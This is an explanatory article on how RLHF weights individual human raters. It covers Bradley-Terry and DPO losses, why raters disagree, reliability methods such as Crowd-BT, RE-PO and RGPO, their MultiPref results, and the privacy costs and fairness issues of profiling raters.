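# Weighting individual raters in RLHF: noise, privacy and aggregation without profiles

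## How raters' choices train a model, and why raters disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its responses. A language model that has only learned to predict text will often ignore an instruction or answer it badly. Developers therefore show raters two or more responses to the same prompt, record each rater's choice as a preference label, and adjust the model to make responses like the preferred ones more likely. Raters are paid annotators or ordinary users who click on the better of two answers.

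Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots and Atari-playing programs this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

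RLHF depends on labels from people who differ in care, skill and taste. To give careful raters' labels more weight, a developer must first find out who is careful, which means linking labels to a person and keeping a record of that person's answers. The record may make the model more accurate, but it also documents what that person thinks.

### From a choice to a trained model

Most RLHF starts from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

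P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a large gap gives near certainty. Elo ratings in chess work the same way.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a real pair of answers as its running example. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

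Now take a reward model, which is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of the next word. Suppose that it currently gives GPT-4's answer a reward of 1 and the other answer 0. The predicted chance that a rater picks GPT-4's answer is then σ(1), or 73%. The penalty for a label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so this label costs −ln 0.73 = 0.31. Had the rater picked "Jacob Zuma", the cost would have been −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training changes the reward model's parameters so as to lower the average cost over all n labels:

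loss = −(1/n) × Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, begins with the observation that the combined goal (high reward, little drift) has an exact solution. If π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the drift penalty, the best model gives a response y the probability

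π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Z is awkward to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and so drops out of the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that applies to the language model directly:

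loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

In the South African example, with β at 0.5, a reward gap of 1 means that the language model's odds of giving GPT-4's answer rather than the other one are e², or about 7.4, times their starting value.

### One label, one vote

Neither loss contains a term for who gave the label. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, DPO's gradient weights each example by how wrongly the model currently ranks the pair. With a reward gap of 1, a label that contradicts the model's ranking gets a weight of 0.73, and a label that agrees with it gets 0.27. A contradicting label gets the larger weight whether it is a careless mistake or a considered correction.

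When every label has equal weight, raters who supply more labels have more influence on the reward model. Suppose one rater prefers short answers and supplies 80 labels, while four others prefer long answers and supply five each. The loss is lowest when the model predicts an 80% chance that the short answer wins, which is a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.4, in favour of short answers, even though four of the five raters prefer long ones. If each rater had equal weight instead, the gap would be the same size but favour long answers.

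The numbers in that example are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports that at one stage roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers treated all the comparisons they kept as "binary and of equal weight". In a companion project on provoking harmful outputs, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 50 of some 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks, and comparisons from such attacks were used to train the model that scored harmlessness.

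InstructGPT uses a slight variation of this loss. Raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues divided each ranking's loss by its number of pairs. This keeps a long ranking from outweighing a short one, but it doesn't correct for a rater who completes ten times as many rankings as a colleague.

### Four reasons why raters disagree

This matters mainly because raters often disagree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, the researchers and their hired labellers made the same choice 38% of the time when judging the sentiment of a passage and 46% of the time when judging summaries. Random guessing would have given 25%. At least four things can cause such disagreement.

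One reason raters disagree is carelessness. A tired rater skims two long answers and picks the tidier one, or clicks on the wrong side of the screen. The same person might well choose differently the next morning.

Another cause of disagreement is lack of expertise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of annotators who must judge how dangerous a text about nuclear reactors or software exploits is. In the harm ratings analysed there, prompts with the same meaning but different wording received scores as much as 100 points apart, apparently because raters reacted to the surface of the text. Crowdworkers at Anthropic often preferred responses with broken web links. Hiring experts leaves much of the disagreement in place. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair of responses.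 When the members of each group agreed with each other, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But across the whole dataset, the two experts judging a pair disagreed with each other about half the time.

Raters also have different tastes. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people to rate the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the respondent's own values averaged 54, with answers spread across the whole scale. Some differences of taste concern how to trade one quality against another. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict. When they judged the qualities separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.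 Separate questions therefore removed the disagreement about the trade-off, but most of the overall disagreement remained.

Finally, a rater may misreport on purpose. A user might vote for the answer that flatters a favourite company even though they think the other one is better. A paid worker might guess what the employer's checkers would choose, and enter that.

Only carelessness and lack of expertise are clearly noise, meaning error about something that has a right answer. A careless label misreports what the rater thinks, and collecting more labels will average the error away. A non-expert's label can be factually wrong about whether a response is true or dangerous. Averaging corrects these errors less well, since raters misled by the same phrasing will err in the same direction.

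Raters also disagree because their tastes differ. If one rater likes brevity and another likes thoroughness, both labels are accurate, and the two will keep disagreeing however often anyone asks them. Averaging this persistent disagreement is a decision about whom the model should please. Misreporting, where a rater gives a false label on purpose, can be hard to distinguish from taste. A developer has good reason to discount such labels, but they aren't random, and a rater who lies consistently will look much like one with strong tastes in the records.

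Much technical work nevertheless treats all disagreement as noise. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites consistency rates of 60% to 70% among annotators, and studies estimating that 20% to 40% of the labels in open preference data are corrupted. It also reports that a reward model trained only on the half of the labels that were easiest to fit led to a better language model than one trained on all of them. This is a practical reason to discard the other labels, but it doesn't show what they were. The researchers looked and saw that some were for pairs that people find hard to tell apart. Others may have reflected minority tastes, and dropping those will look like an improvement to any judge who shares the majority's tastes.

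### Weights of zero and one

Christiano and colleagues dealt with rater error by assuming a fixed amount of it. Their reward model was fitted as if the human had a 10% chance of answering at random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9 × P + 0.05. The 73% in the earlier example becomes 71%. The change matters more at the extremes, because the prediction can never go above 95%, however large the reward gap, and so a single absurd label can never cost more than −ln 0.05, or about 3. The reasoning was that people slip at some constant rate even when the right answer is obvious. It is one rate for everybody, and applying it requires no knowledge of who answered. (Later methods estimate a separate reliability for each rater.)

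OpenAI screened the raters for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Ouyang and colleagues compared the flags and rankings with their own, using about 75% agreement on each as a soft cutoff. They selected about 40 contractors.

Screening is itself a form of weighting. Write w for the weight of the rater who gave a label, and the loss becomes

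loss = −Σ w × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / Σ w

A candidate who passes the test gets w = 1 for every later prompt, and one who fails gets w = 0. Someone who barely passes therefore counts as much as the best rater in the pool, even though a slightly lower score would have excluded them.

It is doubtful that the screening made labels more consistent. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, from the same vendors but without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This doesn't show that the test was useless, because nobody designed the comparison as a trial of screening, and the screening was also meant to select raters who were sensitive to harmful content.

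Bai and colleagues at Anthropic selected workers more loosely. They spot-checked the workers' writing, guessing that good writers would be good judges, and banned a small number whose data was very poor. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. Chance agreement on a choice between two options is 50%, so 63% is only about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement, while InstructGPT's 72.6% is a little under half. In the red-teaming project, reviewers judged whether attacks had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.49 when the five-point scale was reduced to yes or no.

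In the 2022 work, Anthropic's largest reward model was trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, but its predictions matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers' did. We would expect this encouraging result if part of the disagreement was individual error that cancels out over many labels.

Agreement figures alone aren't enough to tell how much disagreement comes from error and how much from differences in taste. Suppose one response in every pair is truly better, and each rater independently picks it 84% of the time. Two raters will then agree on about 73% of pairs, roughly InstructGPT's figure. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 84% of people prefer one response and 16% the other. Two raters drawn at random will again agree about 73% of the time. A developer should correct for error in the first case, but in the second there is none to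 correct, and removing raters with low agreement would mostly remove people with unusual tastes.

Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected had only one rater because of cost, and they noted that more labels per pair would show where raters disagree. They also suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, raters from that group might count for more, which is a reason for unequal weights unrelated to reliability.

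By 2024 the filtering had become much heavier. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the chip company NVIDIA, used up to five annotators per response, kept the three who agreed most, and relied on a vendor that removed people it deemed "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. This filtering removed about half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 on a version of Cohen's kappa, a measure of the same type as Fleiss's. Some of that rise reflects clearer instructions, but some is automatic, because deleting the labels that disagree always raises agreement among the rest.

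Developers disclosed little about their human preference data in 2025 and 2026. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an RLHF textbook, Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The mix of human and AI-generated labels used to train the latest models is also unknown. So outsiders can't tell whether any leading developer weights its raters individually.

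### What the data record about who answered

What a developer can do about unequal raters depends on how far the data link one person's labels together.

Without rater identifiers, a developer can still count votes on a pair, assume that all raters have the same error rate, or drop labels that conflict with others on the same response. But the developer can't tell whether two odd labels came from one eccentric rater or from two tired ones.

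A short-lived link connects some of a rater's answers for a session or a single processing step, then disappears. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such a link to infer the strength of preferences from response times. People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, but some people are faster than others, so response times are comparable only within one rater's work. The method groups comparisons by rater, sorts each group by speed, and trains the reward model to give the quicker choices larger reward gaps. The developer can delete the identifiers after the grouping. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Those tests don't show how much real response times would help.

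A persistent identifier links everything a rater has ever labelled. It can be a random code rather than a name, as long as it stays the same. Without one, nobody can estimate a rater's reliability over months, learn that rater's tastes, or notice that the rater consistently disagrees with colleagues. HelpSteer2's vendor removed people for such disagreement, so it must have had some kind of persistent identifier.

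Three public datasets differ in how much information they keep about individual raters' judgments. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses, each judged on a five-point scale by two crowdworkers and two experts. It keeps the four labels separate and includes the raters' identifiers. Jha notes that few datasets with several raters per pair do this.

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 participants and 21 language models, with a score from 1 to 100 for each response. Each rating has a persistent pseudonymous identifier that links it to the participant's survey answers on demographics and values. But each conversation has only one participant, so no two people rate the same response.

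HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and at least three annotators scored every response on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The dataset contains combined scores but no rater identifiers.

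## Weighting raters by estimated reliability: RE-PO and RGPO

Screening gives each rater a weight of zero or one before the work begins. A finer weight requires an estimate of how often the rater is right. Preference data rarely comes with an answer key to check labels against, but when several raters judge the same items, their disagreements alone can show who makes more mistakes, provided that the items have right answers.

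### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979) worked this out for medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. In their data, five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, and no correct ratings were available to check against. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) later reanalysed the data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

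An example shows why that needn't matter. Suppose three raters judge the same long list of pairs and make mistakes independently. Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 60%. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so Ann and Ben agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs. Ann and Cal agree on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%.

The developer sees only those three agreement rates, but can work out Ann's accuracy from them without checking any answers. A rater's skill above guessing is m = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for a perfect rater. For any two raters, 2 × agreement − 1 equals the product of their m's. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that include Ann and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of Ann's m. So her m is 0.8, which means she is right 90% of the time.

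The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would mean Ann is right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Cal 40%. Those accuracies would produce exactly the same votes, and only the assumption that most raters are right more than half the time rules them out. The calculation also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If Ben and Cal are both misled by the same fluent but wrong answers, they will agree more than they should, which will raise both their scores and lower Ann's.

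Real data has gaps, many raters and more than two possible answers. Dawid and Skene handled this with expectation-maximization (EM), which starts from a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. It then scores each rater against those answers, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the better raters, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure", although in general EM can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

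Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought the idea to comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives rater k a reliability η, the probability that the rater's choice matches the true preference, and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater k records A over B) = η × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

The fixed error rate of Christiano and colleagues is a special case of Crowd-BT, which lets reliability, η, differ between raters. Assuming that everyone answers at random 10% of the time is the same as giving everyone a reliability of 0.95. When a rater's η is 0.5, the formula gives one half whatever the rewards are, so that rater's labels have no effect. When η is 0, each label counts as a vote for the other response.

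In this model, a rater errs as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. Liu and colleagues list several studies that instead represent a rater's reliability or expertise with a parameter β, which usually multiplies the reward gap. A rater with a low β is close to guessing when two responses are similar but still gets the obvious cases right, which is probably closer to how tired people behave.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 100 simulated objects, with ten raters for each of 400 pairs. When the raters were right two thirds of the time on average, Crowd-BT put 86.9% of object pairs in the right order, compared with 80.0% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When they were right only a third of the time, Crowd-BT scored 10.9%, because it started by assuming every rater was perfect and settled on a mostly reversed ranking. Checking each rater on five pairs with known answers raised the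 score to 89.7%.

The gain with real people was small. Chen and colleagues asked 624 crowdworkers which of two passages was harder to read and collected 12,728 judgements. Crowd-BT reached 69.8% accuracy and plain Bradley-Terry 68.2%, each at its best setting. Crowd-BT estimated that about half the workers were perfectly reliable, but workers averaged only about 20 judgements each, which is too few to establish that.

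### RE-PO: reliability from the model in training

Crowd-BT estimates a separate score for every object, which works for a few hundred documents but not for the unlimited variety of responses a language model can write. *RE-PO* (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes the scores from the language model itself. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model in training.

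RE-PO attaches a hidden variable z to every label. It is 1 if the rater recorded the true preference and 0 if the rater recorded the opposite. Nobody observes z, but the developer has two clues. One is the rater's reliability η. The other is p, the probability that the current model gives to the recorded choice, which for DPO comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Bayes' rule combines them into a weight, the probability that the label is correct:

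w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose a rater preferred response A to response B, and the model gives that choice a probability of only 0.3. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, the joint probability is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for a correct label and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for an incorrect one, so w = 0.27/0.34 = 0.79 and the label is probably right. If the rater's reliability is 0.6, the two numbers are 0.18 and 0.28, so w = 0.39 and the same label is probably wrong.

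Training then uses the weight as a soft label:

loss = −[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

With w = 1 this is the ordinary DPO loss. For any other weight, the loss is lowest when p equals w. So if the rater recorded A as better but the weight is below one half, minimizing the loss trains the model to give B the higher probability, 61% in the example.

The training step on the reward gap is proportional to w − p. In the example, the target w is 0.39 and p is 0.3, so the model still moves towards the rater's choice, but the step is only about 13% as large as in plain DPO. Cao and colleagues write that a weight near zero "flips the optimization direction", but the step reverses only when the rater's reliability η is below 0.5, because the odds of w are the odds of p multiplied by the odds of η.

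The table gives the size of the step for one label, computed from these formulas.

| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Plain DPO | RE-PO, reliability 0.9 | RE-PO, reliability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

RE-PO keeps DPO's stronger pull from labels that contradict the model, but only when the contradiction is not too extreme. A label that the model considers very improbable loses nearly all its influence, even if the rater has an excellent record. Discounting such a label is often right. In one case that Cao and colleagues examined, the prompt allowed only a number from 1 to 14 as output, but the recorded winner gave the right number and then added a string of invented exercises. RE-PO gave that label a weight of 0.037.

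The last step sets the rater's reliability to the average weight of that rater's labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues use a running average, with 90% from the old reliability and 10% from the new average. If a rater with a reliability of 0.6 has only one label in a batch and it gets a weight of 0.39, the reliability drops to 0.58. If the model had given that rater's choice a probability of 0.7, the weight would have been 0.78 and the reliability would have risen to 0.62.

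RE-PO stores a single number per rater as the profile. But it requires rater identifiers throughout training, because p and η keep changing and each label must be matched to the rater who gave it. The extra computation causes an average slowdown of about 11%.

### A theorem with a strong assumption

RE-PO includes a proof that repeating the update brings the estimate of a rater's reliability to its true value, from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof requires unlimited data from each rater and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the true preferences exactly. It also requires that the model doesn't give every pair a probability of one half.

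In the proof, if η has its true value, the average of the weights equals η, so the update leaves it unchanged. The log-likelihood of the rater's labels is strictly concave in η, so it has only one maximum and the update has only one fixed point.

However, the theorem assumes a perfectly calibrated model, which is what the developer is trying to build. It shows that someone who already knows the true preferences can work out which raters report them accurately, but not that the model and the raters' reliability scores will correct each other when both start out wrong. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to place high confidence in incorrect labels.

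The experiment testing the theorem used a half-billion-parameter model and copies of a preference dataset with a known share of wrong labels added. The estimates followed the true error rates closely. The added errors were random, though, as the method assumes.

Some outside knowledge of this sort is hard to avoid. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) estimates how attentive ordinary users are when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which is better. The usual quality controls fail there because the company can't plant test questions among a user's own queries or ask for the same judgement twice. Cai and Li instead generate one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, then measure how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. A user who does so 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if the stronger model's answer is better only 60% of the time, or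 clicking mostly at random, if it is always better. The clicks alone can't distinguish these cases, so Cai and Li assume that the stronger model's true win rate is known. They suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it from a few tens of labelled examples.

### RGPO: reliability from the votes alone

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) stay closer to Dawid and Skene in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates the raters' error rates before training, without using the language model's predictions. It requires several raters for each pair.

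Each vote is for A, for B or for a tie, and the true answer is also one of these three. RGPO gives every rater a confusion matrix, a three-by-three table of the chance that the rater records each answer when each answer is true. It can describe habits as well as accuracy: a rater who dislikes committing will have high numbers in the tie column. EM then alternates between the matrices and the answers. For a given pair, the probability that the true answer is t is

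P(t) ∝ π(t) × (product, over the pair's raters, of each one's chance of voting as they did if t is true)

where π(t) is how common answer t is overall.

In an invented example, four raters compare responses A and B. A is better on 40% of pairs, B is better on 40%, and the other 20% are true ties. When one response is better, the two good raters pick it 80% of the time, pick the worse one 10% of the time and record a tie otherwise. The two weaker raters pick the better response 50% of the time and the worse one 30% of the time. On true ties, the good raters record a tie 40% of the time and the weaker ones 30%, and both groups split their remaining votes evenly between A and B. If the good raters vote for A and the weaker ones for B, the score for A is 0.4 × 0.8² × 0.3² = 0.0230, for B 0.4 × 0.1² × 0.5² = 0.0010, and for a tie 0.2 × 0.3² × 0.35² = 0.0022. Dividing A's score by the total gives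 an 88% probability that A is better, whereas a majority vote would be tied.

RGPO trains on the most probable answer and drops the pair if that answer is a tie. It reduces each confusion matrix to a reliability score, the average of the rater's chances of being right for each of the three possible true answers. The good raters score (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8)/3 = 0.67 and the weaker ones 0.43. A rater who always finds the better response but never records a tie also scores only 0.67, because their chance of being right on ties is zero.

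RGPO then computes a weight for the pair as a whole. It leaves out tie votes, adds up the reliability scores behind A and behind B, and turns the sums into shares. In the example, A has 61% and B has 39%. The entropy H of the shares measures how evenly they split, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even one, and s = 1 − H measures consensus. Here s is 0.03, so the pair counts as almost perfectly contested, even though the method has just put its answer at 88% certain. The consensus measure loses most of that confidence because it only adds up the raters' scores, while EM multiplies their evidence together.

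The final weight is

weight = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

with λ = 1 as the default. Huang and colleagues present this as a way to keep contested pairs from misleading the model, but the formula as printed can't do much of that. With s = 0 the weight is 0.50, and with s = 1 it is 0.88. An evenly split vote therefore counts 57% as much as a unanimous one, and no choice of λ brings any weight below one half. (An appendix says that the output is normalised to the range from 0 to 1, a step that the formula doesn't include. If the code includes it, evenly split votes could count for nothing.)

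Estimating the scores first has a privacy advantage over RE-PO, because the developer can delete the rater identifiers before training begins, once each pair has its answer and weight. Until then, though, the profile is more detailed than RE-PO's, since a confusion matrix records a person's habits rather than just an overall score.

### Results on MultiPref

Both teams trained models on MultiPref, which has 227 raters, and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2. For each of the benchmark's 805 instructions, a language model judges whether the trained model's answer is better than a reference answer. The table shows win rates in percent, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. SimPO and IPO are variants of DPO with different losses.

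| Method and loss | Starting model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO, DPO | Mistral 7B | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| RE-PO, DPO | Llama 3 8B | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| RGPO, DPO | Llama 3 8B | 35.55 | 38.30 |
| RGPO, DPO | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.82 | 51.95 |
| RGPO, SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 60.45 | 63.29 |
| RGPO, SimPO | Qwen2.5 7B | 73.09 | 80.05 |
| RGPO, IPO | Llama 3 8B | 42.04 | 42.94 |
| RGPO, IPO | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.56 | 55.82 |

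All eight differences are gains. Cao and colleagues repeated their evaluation with another judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and got improvements of 2.7 and 4.1 points. Huang and colleagues also report uncorrected win rates and results on Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark of 500 queries. RGPO improved the result in 16 of their 18 comparisons on MultiPref, and seven of those gains were statistically significant. Both losses were on Arena-Hard with Qwen, where DPO fell from 78.2% to 77.1% and IPO from 81.3% to 80.9%.

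It is much less clear that knowing the individual raters produced these gains. On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues compared RE-PO only with plain DPO, and not with a version that gives all 227 raters the same reliability, which would settle the question for RE-PO. On another dataset, which has no rater identifiers, they treated all the labels as the work of a single virtual rater, and RE-PO still improved on DPO by 7.0 points with Mistral and 3.3 with Llama. Giving less weight to labels that are unlikely under the model may therefore account for much of the benefit.

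RE-PO's results also depend on the initial reliability setting. In ablations with Mistral on the data without identifiers, an initial reliability of 0.9 gave a win rate of 35.5%, while 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 all gave about 31%. Plain DPO gave 28.5%. A developer would have to find the right value by trial.

Huang and colleagues took their method apart more thoroughly, using DPO with Llama on MultiPref:

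| Labels | Weights | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Equal | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Majority vote | Consensus, scaled | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| RGPO's estimate | Equal | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| RGPO's estimate | Consensus, raw (0 to 1) | 35.54 | not reported |
| RGPO's estimate | Consensus, scaled | 38.30 | 46.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from the estimated labels. The consensus weights don't help with majority-vote labels, and in their raw form, which gives an even split zero weight, they eliminate the whole gain. Huang and colleagues attribute this to smaller weights weakening training. That can't be the whole explanation, because raw weights shifted to average one reached only 36.36%, still below the result with equal weights.

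Random variation may be a bigger problem. Changing λ from 2.5 to 3 hardly alters the weights. The weight for a unanimous vote falls from 0.69 to 0.66, and the weight for an even split stays at 0.50. Yet the win rate rose from 36.40% to 39.08%. Those 2.7 points are about as large as RGPO's gain over DPO in this setting, and the published settings list a single random seed. The seven-point improvement of SimPO with Qwen is harder to attribute to chance.

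RGPO also changes which pairs the model is trained on. Majority voting produces ties on 12% of MultiPref's pairs, while RGPO's estimate produces ties on 29%. Both versions drop their ties, so RGPO trains on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177, about 19% fewer. Huang and colleagues report shorter training times as a separate advantage, but the saving is also about 19%, as one would expect from the smaller dataset alone.

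Choosing those pairs may not require estimates of individual raters. Huang and colleagues tried a simpler filter that removed judgements raters had marked as unsure or as guesses. It gave 36.08% on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.20% on Arena-Hard, but it removed only 4% of the judgements. A fairer comparison would count votes and drop the most contested 19% of the usable pairs, which requires no rater identifiers.

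All these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Huang and colleagues say that noisy labels may harm larger models less, but that systematic conflicts between raters would still affect them. Automatic judges rather than people compared the models' answers, and the judges' preferences may match the majority's.

### Raters with few labels, and positions in place of people

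On MultiPref, RGPO's reliability scores average 0.646, and most lie between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that the tail of raters below 0.4 had mostly labelled very few pairs, so the method had little data for estimating their reliability.

Such people score low instead of average because of how the formulas work. If a rater gave only one label, a vote for A, every row of that rater's confusion matrix is estimated from that vote and gives A a probability of 1. The rater therefore appears to be always right when A is better and always wrong otherwise, which gives a score of (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or one third. A vote for B or for a tie would have given the same score, so the score contains no information about the rater. In a personnel file, though, it would look like evidence of very poor work.

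Pullin and colleagues point out that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including some in the original study of anaesthetists, and that these are rarely plausible. To avoid this, their software by default adds roughly eight made-up ratings to each row for every rater, 60% of them correct, so that one correct rating moves an estimate to about 0.64 instead of 1. Another version, partial pooling, uses all the raters to estimate what a typical rater is like, then moves the estimates for raters with few labels towards that. The published version of RGPO uses neither method.

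One version of HelpSteer2 keeps the separate annotations but doesn't identify who made them. Huang and colleagues therefore treated each of the six positions in the annotation list as one "rater", so all the annotations in the first position, for example, counted as the work of the same person. The resulting scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699.

They argue that positions can serve as a substitute because their annotations differ systematically. Some positions have higher average scores, and others have larger score gaps between the two responses. But responses did not all receive the same number of annotations, so the later positions are filled only for some pairs. Those pairs may be unlike the rest, so the positions could differ even if every annotator behaved identically.

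RGPO still improved 16 of 18 comparisons on HelpSteer2. For Qwen, it mostly limited the harm done by training, since every Qwen model trained on the dataset, with or without RGPO, did worse on AlpacaEval 2 than the original model. The gains did not come from knowledge of individual raters, because RGPO had none. RE-PO and RGPO have thus both beaten their baselines on data that don't identify anyone, which complicates the case for keeping persistent identifiers.

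### If there is no single true preference

RE-PO and RGPO both assume that every pair has one true preference and that a rater who departs from it has made an error. The experiments don't test this assumption. It is reasonable for questions of fact, but it makes a careful rater with unusual tastes look unreliable.

Suppose 80% of people prefer the longer answer on every pair, and a perfectly calibrated model gives that answer a probability of 0.8. One rater reads everything closely and always prefers the shorter answer. RE-PO starts this rater at a reliability of 0.9. The estimate falls to 0.69 after one full round of updates, then to 0.36, then to 0.12, and continues towards zero. Once it is below 0.5, the rater's votes for short answers push the model towards long ones. Another rater, who always picks the longer answer without reading either, ends up with a reliability of 1.

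Few people disagree with the majority about everything. If a rater shares the majority's taste on only half of these pairs, their reliability settles at exactly 0.5, and RE-PO then ignores all of their labels, including the ones that nobody would dispute.

Cao and colleagues tried four starting values and found a group of low-scoring raters in MultiPref each time, which they took as evidence that RE-PO detects noisy raters. They describe these raters' labels as "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences". This accurately describes what RE-PO measures, but it fits careless and dissenting raters equally well. Whether any method could tell the two apart from their votes is a separate question.

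Huang and colleagues acknowledge the objection. They say that their hidden preference is a statistical summary of the votes and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, and their summary for lay readers accepts that people may have different standards. If so, "reliability" means closeness to the statistical summary, and it isn't obvious why the closest raters should count for more. They also list cultural background, along with ability and attention, among the reasons raters vary in reliability.

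RGPO's examples show where the premise holds and where it fails. When a model gave two answers to the question of what a Sierpinski triangle is, all four raters preferred the same one. When it gave two lists of sensible tips for keeping food warm, the raters split two against two. RGPO still declared the first list the winner, although the question hardly had a right answer.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to decide when the premise is appropriate, by distinguishing three roles for raters. Raters can apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can represent the public, with authority to make decisions that bind the developer even when the developer disagrees. Agreement between raters is a sensible check on people who apply someone else's standard or report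 a fact, but not on people who represent a population, because a representative sample should disagree as much as the population does.

By that reasoning, a developer could weight raters by reliability when they judge whether an answer is true, and equally when they judge whether it is too long. Coyne similarly recommends splitting the annotation task into separate dimensions and choosing a suitable procedure for each. MultiPref's raters judged helpfulness separately, and Huang and colleagues used only those judgements, but helpfulness itself involves both fact and taste.

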